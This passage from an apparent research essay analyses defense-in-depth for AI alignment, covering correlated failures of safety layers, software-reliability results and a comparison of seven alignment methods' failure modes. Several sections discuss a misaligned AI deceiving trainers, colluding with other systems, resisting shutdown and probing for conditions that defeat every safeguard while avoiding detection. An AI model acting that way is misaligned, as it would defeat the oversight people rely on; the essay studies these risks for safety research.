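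However, a theorem from 1978, which Kleinberg and Raghu also apply, limits how badly she can do. If she chooses K methods greedily, she gets at least 1 − ((K − 1)/K)^K of the best possible value. This fraction is 75% for two methods and about 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as K grows. The theorem requires that an empty set has zero value, that adding a method never lowers the value, and that returns diminish.

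At any stage of the greedy selection, adding all K members of the best set would close the whole gap between the current value and the best value. Because returns diminish, their separate contributions add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/K of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after K steps the remaining gap is at most ((K − 1)/K)^K of the best value.

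For alignment, finding out where each method fails is likely to be harder than computing the best combination. Seven methods form only 21 pairs and 35 triples, and a developer who knew where each method fails could check them all in a moment. The greedy procedure matters more as a description of what sensible funders might do, since they usually add one project at a time to an existing collection. The theorem is reassuring for them only if they judge each new project by its marginal contribution, which also requires knowing where the existing methods fail.

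If methods failed independently, their success rates would be enough to choose between sets of them. A and B would together succeed 94% of the time, A and C 88%, and B and C 82%, so the two strongest methods would make the best pair. Funding a weak method over a stronger one therefore requires some reason to think that the weak method works where the others don't, beyond the general idea that more layers are safer.

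### Two meanings of "complementary"

C is complementary to A because it succeeds where A fails. Economists instead call two goods complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Printers and ink are complements, while tea and coffee are usually substitutes.

By that definition, layers of protection are substitutes whenever any one of them is enough to prevent an accident. Suppose the first layer fails with probability p1, the second fails with probability p2, and their failures are independent. The chance of an accident is p1 with only the first layer and p1 × p2 with both, so adding the second layer reduces it by p1(1 − p2). This reduction shrinks as the first layer improves. If the second layer fails half the time, adding it lowers the chance of an accident by ten percentage points when the first fails 20% of the time,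 but by only one point when the first fails 2% of the time.

RLHF and representation engineering could be an example. RLHF may train a model to be honest with its users. If it doesn't, representation engineering may still prevent the harm by suppressing the internal pattern associated with deception. The better RLHF works, the less often the developer needs representation engineering, but the second method is still worth having because it halves the remaining risk in the numerical example.

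When methods are valued only for their coverage, having one never makes another more useful. If one method works in conditions 1 to 5 and another in conditions 6 to 10, each adds 50 percentage points of coverage whether or not the other is present, so the two are neutral. If their coverage overlaps, each adds less when the other is present, which makes them substitutes. Kleinberg and Raghu nevertheless use "complementarity" for coverage and "synergy" for cases in which members raise each other's value, so their terms are easy to confuse with the ones used here.

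Synergy arises when every part has to work. If two parts succeed independently with probabilities s1 and s2, the whole succeeds with probability s1 × s2, and an improvement in one part is worth more the better the other part is. RLHF has this structure, since excellent raters are of little use if the reward model learns the wrong thing from their ratings. The safety case based on debate has it too, because it rests on four claims that must all be true. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of being true, the whole argument would have only about a 66% chance of holding.

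Where money should go depends on whether a system needs all its components to work or just one. Suppose one component succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, and a grant could raise either by ten points. If either component is enough, the system starts at 95%, and improving the strong component adds five points while improving the weak one adds only one. If both are needed, the system starts at 45%, and improving the strong component adds five points while improving the weak one adds nine. So a funder who sees one line of research lagging behind the others has to know whether the others depend on it before she can conclude that it needs more money.

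*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) draws a related distinction for public goods, which benefit a whole community. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, while under a best-shot rule it gets as much as the largest provides. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) applies both rules to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with a city under attack. The city's safety may depend on the lowest point of its wall if it has only one, but if it has several, perhaps only the highest wall matters.

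Defense in depth can be worthwhile even though, in Varian's best-shot case, the lower walls are a waste and it is most efficient for one builder to do all the work. Varian takes the maximum over efforts whose sizes are known, while the developer takes it over successes and failures that she can't predict. C is valuable because she has to choose before she knows the condition. If she knew that she would face condition 3, she could use A and leave out C.

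Many systems combine both structures, as Varian notes. Suppose the raters and the second network in RLHF each do their part 90% of the time, and RLHF therefore succeeds 81% of the time. Perfect raters would add nine points. If the developer also uses a method that works half the time, independently of RLHF, at least one of the two methods works 90.5% of the time, and perfect raters would add only 4.5 points. The two parts of RLHF are complements, but RLHF as a whole and the extra method are substitutes.

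### Methods that are useless apart

Greedy choice fails completely under extreme synergy, where methods help only in combination. Suppose one team working on representation engineering can find the internal pattern for deception but can't alter it, and another can alter any pattern but doesn't know which one to alter. Neither team's work would make the model safer by itself, but together they would make it safe in, say, nine conditions out of ten.

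A funder who can pay for two projects might pick whichever adds the most at each step. If one option is an unrelated method that works in three conditions, she will choose it first, because the other two projects each score zero on their own. Neither of them adds anything to it, so she ends up at 30% instead of the 90% she would get by funding those two together. If the unrelated method worked in only one condition, she would still choose it first and end up at 10%. The greedy guarantee requires diminishing returns, and it doesn't apply here because the value of changing a pattern rises from zero to 90 points once somebody has found the right one.

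Better individual tests can't solve this problem either. Kleinberg and Raghu model synergy as a network in which a team is worth the number of links between its members, so anyone alone is worth zero. They prove that choosing members by any individual score can't reliably produce a team close to the best one.

The funder can avoid the mistake by treating the two projects as one option, as researchers already do when they describe representation engineering as a single method. This works well when somebody understands why the parts belong together. The value of a combination is much harder to learn from experience. A bandit player would give up on bismuth, for example, because parts that work together can do poorly when tried separately.

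Methods can also become complements because of how the condition arises. The calculations so far assume that it arises by chance. Suppose instead that a capable misaligned AI can find and exploit any condition in which all the safeguards fail. A alone then gives no protection, because the AI will choose condition 9 or 10, and C alone gives none either. Together they leave no condition to exploit. Two methods that are substitutes against accidents therefore become complements against a perfect opponent. A funder who cares mainly about such an opponent should be wary of judging each project by what it adds immediately, because a project that closes one of two remaining gaps adds nothing until another project closes the second. No real opponent is perfect, so the value of adding a method probably lies somewhere between these two cases.

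### Can diversity beat ability?

A well-known argument for diverse groups seems to support choosing B and C over A and B. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each problem solver has three step sizes, for example 1, 4 and 11, and moves forward by one of them whenever this leads to a higher value. When one solver gets stuck, the next continues from the same point, and the group stops when none of them can find a higher value.

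With step sizes up to 12, groups of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.56, and groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. According to Hong and Page, this is because the best solvers tend to be similar and so get stuck in the same places. With groups of 20, the advantage of the random groups shrank to about one point. In one run, individual solvers averaged between 84.3 and 87.3, so random solvers were only slightly less able than the best ones.

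Hong and Page also state a theorem giving conditions under which a random group of solvers beats a group of the best. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The missing condition is that no two solutions have the same value. In the corrected theorem, the random group is so large that it almost certainly contains every type of solver, including the best, while the other group consists entirely of copies of the best solver. Those copies achieve no more together than one does alone. The theorem assumes that a single solver sometimes fails and that all types together always succeed, so the random group wins.

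This criticism of the theorem seems decisive, but Thompson's criticism of the simulation is less so. She reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she concludes that the benefit comes from randomness and not from diversity. But the measure is crude. It counts the step sizes 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different because no number is in the same position. Thompson's result shows that this measure is a bad way to choose a group, but some difference between solvers must still matter, because ten copies of one solver would do no better than one. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes, more moderately, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

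The argument for C follows from counting conditions, so it doesn't depend on any of this. It also doesn't imply that methods should differ as much as possible. A method that worked only in condition 9 would have no overlap with A, but it would add only ten points to A, while C adds twenty despite overlapping with A in two conditions.

Group problem-solving also differs from coverage in what a group can achieve. Suppose one solver, starting from a value of 40, gets stuck at 70, and another, starting from the same value, gets stuck at 60. If they work separately and keep the better result, they get 70. If the second solver continues from where the first stopped, she might reach 90, which neither could have reached alone. This is impossible under coverage, because a set succeeds in a condition only if one of its members would have succeeded there alone.

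Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, makes much the same distinction. He compares coverage to a portfolio of stocks, which protects an investor because some stocks do well when others do badly. But people, unlike stocks, can build on each other's ideas. If one engineer suggests splitting a welding task in two and another suggests gluing on a piece of trim first, the factory has three possible improvements to try, because it can also do both.

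Researchers who work on different alignment methods can clearly help each other in this way, but the methods themselves may or may not do so once they are in use. Training with one method might make another work better, and the pair could then succeed where each would have failed alone. It might equally disturb the internal patterns that the other method relies on, so that adding a method makes the system less safe. The coverage calculation assumes this can't happen. A developer who has tested two methods only separately can't tell which effect they will have together.

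## When layers of protection fail together

Even when two methods don't interfere with each other, testing them separately doesn't show how often they fail in the same conditions. Dung and Mai give the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. If the failures were perfectly correlated, so that either all ten layers failed or none did, they would fail together 10% of the time, and ten layers would protect no better than one.

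If n independent layers each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability p^n. Sometimes (1 − p)^n is given instead, but that is the probability that every layer works. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all work about 35% of the time, but a developer needs only one of them to work.

### Partly correlated layers

Most real layers presumably lie between these extremes. The correlation coefficient ρ is 0 when two layers fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. Let X be 1 when the first layer fails and 0 when it works, and let Y be the same for the second layer. If both layers fail with probability p, X and Y each have variance p(1 − p). The chance that both layers fail is the average of XY, which equals p² plus the covariance of X and Y. Because the two variances are equal, ρ is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), and so:

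chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

At p = 0.1, the probability that both layers fail is 1% for ρ = 0, 3.7% for ρ = 0.3 and 10% for ρ = 1. Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the risk. Once one layer has failed, the other fails 37% of the time instead of 10%.

A developer might therefore do better to add a much less reliable layer if it fails independently of the first. If the first layer fails 10% of the time, an equally reliable second layer whose failures have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's leaves a 3.7% chance that both fail, while an independent layer that fails 30% of the time leaves a 3% chance. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor methods whose failures are less correlated with those of other methods, even over more reliable ones.

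Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving each layer. If both layers' failure rates fell from 10% to 1%, the chance of both failing would fall a hundredfold if their failures were independent, but only about twelvefold if ρ stayed at 0.3.

With three or more layers, knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to tell how often all the layers fail together. For example, suppose three layers face four equally likely conditions. The first condition defeats all three layers, and each of the others defeats a different single layer. Every layer then fails half the time and every pair fails together a quarter of the time, as if the layers were independent. But all three fail together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. If three of the conditions each defeated a different pair and the fourth defeated nothing, the rates for single layers and pairs would be the same, but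 all three layers would never fail together.

### Common causes

One simple way to model many layers is to assume that, with probability c, a common cause disables all of them at once. Otherwise each layer fails independently with probability q. The chance of a total failure is then:

c + (1 − c)q^n

Adding layers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves c unchanged, so the probability that every layer fails can't fall below c. The table compares independent layers with layers that have a 1% chance of failing together from a common cause. In both columns, each layer by itself fails 10% of the time (which makes q about 9.1% in the second).

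| Layers | Total failure if independent | Total failure with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

Ten layers from the last column fail together 100 million times as often as ten independent ones, even though the correlation between any two is only about 0.09, which a developer might think she could safely ignore. With three such layers, she gains almost nothing from a fourth and should look for ways to remove the common cause. Someone who thinks that alignment has one central difficulty, which defeats every current method, is in effect claiming that c is large.

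If a layer fails 10% of the time, and 1% of the time it fails from a cause that disables every layer, then one in ten of its failures comes from that common cause. Engineers call this fraction the β-factor. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites earlier work on hardware in which the β-factor ranged from 0.07 to 0.4 in the available data, so 0.1 is not an extreme assumption. In an example from the same work, a system needs at least two of its three components to function and may fail at most once in 1,000 uses. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time once the engineers allow for common causes.

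Littlewood adds that the β-factor might not stay constant as components improve. The techniques that make each component more reliable might mostly remove its individual faults and leave those it has in common with other components. In that case, shared failures would make up a growing proportion of those that remain. He found little hard evidence either way.

Testing the whole system to confirm the figure of once in ten billion would take too many trials to be practical. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. By the same calculation, once in ten billion would take about 46 billion trials, all run in realistic conditions without changing the system. In practice, so small a figure can only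 come from assuming independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for separately written programs at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

### Why separately written programs fail together

The best-developed theory of shared failures comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the answer that most of them give. Early supporters hoped that programs written by teams who didn't communicate would fail independently.

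Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was probably mistaken, even if the teams work separately. Some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood gives the example of flight software, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program than level flight in good weather. If one team gets the landing wrong, that is evidence that the problem was hard, so another team's program is more likely to fail there too, even though neither failure causes the other.

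For an input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows in advance which input will come up, so the overall chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs. By the definition of variance, this is:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the figure that independence would give, and the variance is the error from assuming independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Two separately written programs can be expected to fail independently only in that case.

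Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that land tails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% of the time in another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

The error can be much larger than this. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a program with five possible inputs, one of which comes up 99% of the time and never causes a failure. Each of the other four causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program then fails 0.58% of the time. If programs failed independently, two would fail together about 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Adding a second program therefore prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

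In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in input difficulty that they assumed, it would take 17 programs. Adding programs can also stop reducing the failure rate, because it doesn't help on inputs that most programs get wrong. The average failure rate can even rise as the number of programs grows.

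Layers of protection can tolerate more failures than a vote, since one working layer is enough. The chance that all n layers fail is the average of θ^n, where θ is now how often a layer of this kind fails in a given condition. The common-cause model is the special case in which θ is 1 with probability c and q otherwise. If a rare condition defeats each layer 90% of the time instead of always, extra layers eventually help, but ten layers would still all fail together in that condition about 35% of the time.

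For alignment research, this means separate groups don't automatically produce complementary methods. Limited communication may keep a field from settling too early on one idea, as in Zollman's simulations. But if two groups work on the same kind of method and struggle with the same conditions, their methods will tend to fail together even if the groups have never communicated.

### An experiment with 27 programs

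A year later, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption directly. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, which differed between programs so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

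Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, we would expect about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence, but their test statistic was so far above the threshold that the 99% figure greatly understates the strength of the result.

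Programs written at different universities also failed on the same cases, so a shared university doesn't explain the shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. If those two programs had been independent, they would probably have had no failures in common. But another Irvine program failed 260 times, never on a case where a Virginia program failed. The average correlation is therefore a poor guide to the correlation between a particular pair.

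Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true when the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

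Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may catch unusual slips more easily than common misunderstandings. The second possibility is worrying for alignment because developers who test their methods and fix what they find could be left mainly with failures that the methods share.

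The experiment has clear limits. Most of the programmers had worked in the field for less than a year outside their studies, none of the programs was much longer than 1,000 lines, and all of them addressed the same problem. Knight and Leveson say the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment more strongly, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accuse some of these critics of misdescribing the work. However, Littlewood and colleagues report that later experiments also found dependent failures.

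Correlation made the benefit of extra versions smaller and harder to predict, but didn't remove it. Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed under majority voting. According to Littlewood and colleagues, these groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably worse than some single programs. In all the controlled experiments Littlewood and colleagues knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than individual versions.

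Interest in the technique has recently revived. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing many versions of a program. But if one model writes all the versions, it may well repeat the same misunderstanding in each, so they might add less reliability than their number suggests.

### Deliberate differences

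Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to versions that come from a single pool of programs, so that the same inputs are hard for all of them. In Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), the versions can come from different development methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each development method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the chance that one program of each type fails is:

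(average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one type tend to be easy for the other, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In an example with two equally likely conditions, type A layers fail 2% of the time in the first condition and 18% in the second. Type B layers have the reverse rates, so each type fails 10% of the time overall. Two type A layers would fail together 1.64% of the time, compared with 1% for two independent layers and 0.36% for one layer of each type.

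Even if the covariance is positive, a mixed pair of layers can't be worse than the average of two type A layers and two type B layers, because (θA − θB)² is never negative and so 2θAθB is at most θA² + θB². But a mixed pair can still be worse than two layers of the better type, so if type B were unreliable in every condition, its being different wouldn't make it a good choice.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, distinguish three ways of seeking differences between components. In "separation", designers only try to isolate the components from common influences, which at best makes their failures independent. In "forced diversity", designers make the components different without necessarily knowing how this will affect failures. In "tailored diversity", they know enough about the causes of failure to make each layer especially strong against the threats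 most likely to get through the others. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different procedures for finding software faults did better together than independence would predict, which shows that failures can be negatively related in practice as well as in theory.

Separation can also create risks. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of several aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for its 777. Keeping the versions separate would have limited communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. Such errors could have affected every version, so guarding against shared programming errors might have made shared requirements errors more likely.

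Methods as different as RLHF and representation engineering are closer to forced diversity than to two teams writing the same program, so Littlewood and Miller's model fits them better. Two variants of RLHF are closer to Eckhardt and Lee's case. Under Littlewood and Miller's model, different methods could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but whether a particular pair does depends on where each method fails, which can't be inferred from technical differences alone.

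### Opponents who choose the conditions

All of these calculations assume that the conditions arise by chance. A capable misaligned AI might instead look for conditions in which every layer fails, and correlations measured in ordinary use would then understate the risk. This is probably the strongest objection to applying the mathematics of software reliability to AI safety.

The five-input example shows how large the understatement could be. In ordinary use, two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time. If an opponent always supplied the hardest input, on which 70% of programs fail, they would fail together 49% of the time. The failures would then be independent, since 49% is 70% of 70%. An opponent can therefore make a total failure far more likely without raising the correlation between failures.

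An opponent who knew which two programs were running would always succeed if some input made both fail, as is true of some pairs in the example, and would never succeed otherwise.

A version of the same objection in computer security is that someone who can defeat one copy of a defense will have no trouble defeating two. This is a good argument against identical copies but a much weaker one against defenses that differ. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that probabilities still make sense for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't know everything about the system and its owner doesn't know what they will do. But they admit that past data are almost useless for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. A highly capable misaligned AI seems closer to that case than to a crowd of vandals whose behavior people can study.

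Defenders of layered safety reply with the two precautions already mentioned, secrecy about the safeguards and limits on the AI's abilities. They add that the AI can't easily probe for safeguards without setting off an alarm.

How much the AI's ignorance helps depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Say that one condition in 100 defeats every layer, and the AI can only guess which. A single guess succeeds 1% of the time, but with 100 independent guesses the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If the developers detect half of all failed attempts and permanently shut the system down the first time they detect one, its chance of ever succeeding is only about 2%. If they detect only 5% of failed attempts, the chance is about 17%. Most of the protection therefore comes from detecting failures and acting on them. The protection would be weaker if other copies of the AI could learn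 from the failed attempts.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Researchers publish much of their work on safeguards, and an AI may have been trained on it. Developers could keep the details of a particular system private, but outside experts would then find it harder to check whether the layers share a weakness.

Limiting the AI's abilities doesn't depend on secrecy, so this part of the reply seems stronger. But it makes the system less useful and can introduce its own common cause of failure. If several layers are adequate only because the AI's abilities are limited, an unexpected jump in ability could weaken all of them at once.

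The reply therefore refutes the claim that layers are worthless against an intelligent opponent. It doesn't show that correlations measured in ordinary use are a safe guide to the risk, and developers should treat estimates based on them as optimistic.

The objection is weaker for training methods than for monitoring or containment. Training methods are supposed to prevent the AI from becoming an opponent, and two of them may fail together by accident, for example because human raters misjudged the same kind of answer. The ordinary mathematics of correlated failure is a reasonable starting point for such cases, but it becomes much less reliable if a model starts to hide its aims during training.

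## Evidence on whether alignment methods cover each other's failures

Dung and Mai believe they were the first to study directly how much the failure modes of alignment methods overlap. They reasoned about each method from the existing literature instead of running experiments, and they call the result exploratory and uncertain.

### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai judged their seven methods against seven general failure modes:

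- *Safety tax.* Developers can't or won't pay what the method costs, usually in lost performance.
- *Capability jumps.* AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities improve in sudden leaps.
- *Early deception.* Models develop a strong tendency to pretend to be aligned early in their training.
- *Collusion.* AI systems cooperate to undermine methods in which one system trains or checks another.
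- *Emergent misalignment.* Fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other areas, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code.
- *Hard evaluation.* Judging a task well is not much easier than doing it.
- *Dangerous generalization.* A model behaves well in training and badly in unfamiliar situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the condition a failure mode of the method. Their verdicts are the same in the preprint and the conference version, which appeared in July 2026.

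| Method | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
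| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering require few resources beyond those for normal training. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task. Debate takes several rounds and a human judge, but AI judges or a small amount of debate training might make it practical.

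Methods that rely on human judgment could fail with a very capable system. Dung and Mai compare a person judging a debate between superintelligent systems to a gorilla judging a debate between people. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are vulnerable to sudden jumps in capability, because an older model may give poor feedback to a far more capable successor. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work at any level of capability, since it acts on the internal patterns that drive behavior. This is one of their more optimistic views, because researchers would still have to find the right patterns in a system they barely understand.

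Early deception threatens RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization because a model could behave well until training ends. Representation engineering may also be vulnerable because researchers apply it after the model has acquired its abilities, when it might already know how to mislead them. In a debate, an honest opponent could expose a deceptive system, and a Scientist AI without goals would have no reason to deceive anyone. Collusion is a danger only where AI systems judge, supervise or oppose each other, so it does not threaten RLHF.

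Experiments have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF. Dung and Mai see no reason why RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization or debate would prevent it, since all three would probably keep the usual pretraining. Representation engineering might prevent it, because other researchers have traced the problem to internal patterns associated with "evil" personas, which developers could suppress. The difficulty of evaluating outputs affects the four methods in which somebody has to judge them. Dangerous generalization affects every method except Scientist AI, which doesn't rely on alignment training. Under representation engineering, for example, a model might learn to deceive people more skillfully instead of learning to stop.

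### Which pairs cover the most

Counting the definite failure modes that two methods have in common gives the following numbers:

| | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| RLAIF | – | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak-to-strong | – | – | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Debate | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
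| Representation engineering | – | – | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Scientist AI | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical failure modes, so by this count neither covers the other's failures. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalization. Scientist AI shares no definite failure mode with five of the other six methods, but some of these results depend on the unclear verdicts. If all the unclear verdicts turned out to be failures, Scientist AI would share three failure modes with debate but still none with representation engineering.

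Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization is very risky. They recommend much more research on adding debate to the usual training process and, if debate helps, adding representation engineering as well. They consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising but costly, and prefer Scientist AI because it doesn't depend on human annotations and has no obvious performance ceiling. They would also prioritize research on how models generalize from alignment training, since six of the seven methods depend on it.

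The pairs of methods that look best are the hardest to combine. Of the four methods that developers can easily use together, three have nearly the same failure modes. Adding representation engineering to any of those three would help, but early deception and dangerous generalization would remain. Debate could cover early deception, but no one yet knows whether it works in practice. Even if it does, a small amount of debate training might come too late to prevent deception that starts in pretraining.

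Representation engineering and Scientist AI might be combined in two ways. Researchers could try to find and adjust a Scientist AI's internal patterns, since it would still be a neural network. Alternatively, a Scientist AI could check a conventional model to which developers had applied representation engineering. The methods wouldn't have to be technically compatible in the second case because they protect different systems, but those systems might collude.

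Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes such resistance less likely. A reserve method doesn't have to work alongside the current one, so developers could use pairs of methods that can't be combined. But they would have to notice the need to switch, and a deceptive model would try to keep them from noticing.

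### Problems with the count

Dung and Mai's verdicts are judgments, and their discussion doesn't always match their table. They write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table has "no" for both. Counting both would give the method four failure modes instead of two and make it look much less promising. They call capability jumps a failure mode of Scientist AI in the discussion but unclear in the table. They describe dangerous generalization as a key failure mode of representation engineering but later write as if it weren't one. They also describe that method's safety tax as low in one place and moderate in another.

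The comparison of pairs mostly holds despite these discrepancies. Leaving cost aside, debate and representation engineering share one failure mode or none, depending on the reading, and representation engineering and Scientist AI share none on either reading. The discrepancies most weaken the case for iterated amplification.

A more serious problem is that the count gives every failure mode the same weight. A "yes" requires only a non-negligible chance of failure, so it could mean a 2% chance or a 98% chance. The conditions may also differ in likelihood, and several can hold at once.

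Suppose each of the seven conditions holds 10% of the time, independently of the others, and always defeats the methods marked "yes". Suppose also that unclear verdicts count as "no" and that a system is safe as long as one of its methods works. Representation engineering would then fail 19% of the time, debate would fail 41% of the time, and both would fail together 13% of the time. Using both would be a modest improvement on representation engineering alone, even though they share only one failure mode. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization would each fail 47% of the time, and using both would not lower that rate.

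If dangerous generalization were three times as likely, representation engineering would fail 37% of the time, and adding debate would reduce this only to 32%. The value of combining the two methods therefore depends heavily on how likely dangerous generalization is, since it is the one failure mode that neither covers.

Even representation engineering and Scientist AI would fail together 1.9% of the time. No single condition makes both fail, but early deception could make representation engineering fail while nobody is willing to pay for Scientist AI. Cost also differs from the other failure modes because it stops developers from using a method, rather than making the method fail in use. A developer who has already decided to pay for Scientist AI can ignore the cost column.

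Counting shared failure modes could also overstate how often methods fail together. Dangerous generalization covers many situations, and a model might generalize badly from RLHF in some of them and from representation engineering in others. But Dung and Mai say their list of failure modes is not exhaustive, so methods that look complementary may share other weaknesses.

The analysis is probably most useful for ruling out pairs of methods. If two methods depend on the same kind of feedback and the same training process, there is good reason to doubt that either will cover the other's failures. Having few listed failure modes in common is much weaker evidence that two methods are complementary.

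### Errors that language models have in common

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization both use one AI to judge or teach another, so part of their value depends on whether different models make different mistakes. Researchers have measured this on a large scale.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the other had 71 models and about 14,000 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the one with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

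Models from the same company agreed more often, but choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company raised agreement by about two percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair, whoever made them. On the larger leaderboard, the effect of accuracy was smaller, about five points, and a shared company or architecture mattered slightly more. This complicates the choice of judges, because developers normally want them to be as accurate as possible.

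A measure of whether models make the same errors is more relevant to some safety arrangements than to others. If two independent layers both fail to stop an attack, it doesn't matter whether they fail in the same way. But a judge model that makes the same error as the model it is evaluating will approve the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially when both came from the same company.

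They also simulated a job market that resembles a system of layers. Each firm used a language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The models' rankings were clearly not independent, but the 20% figure overstates how often they made the same mistake, because some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject.

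Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because they are both usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

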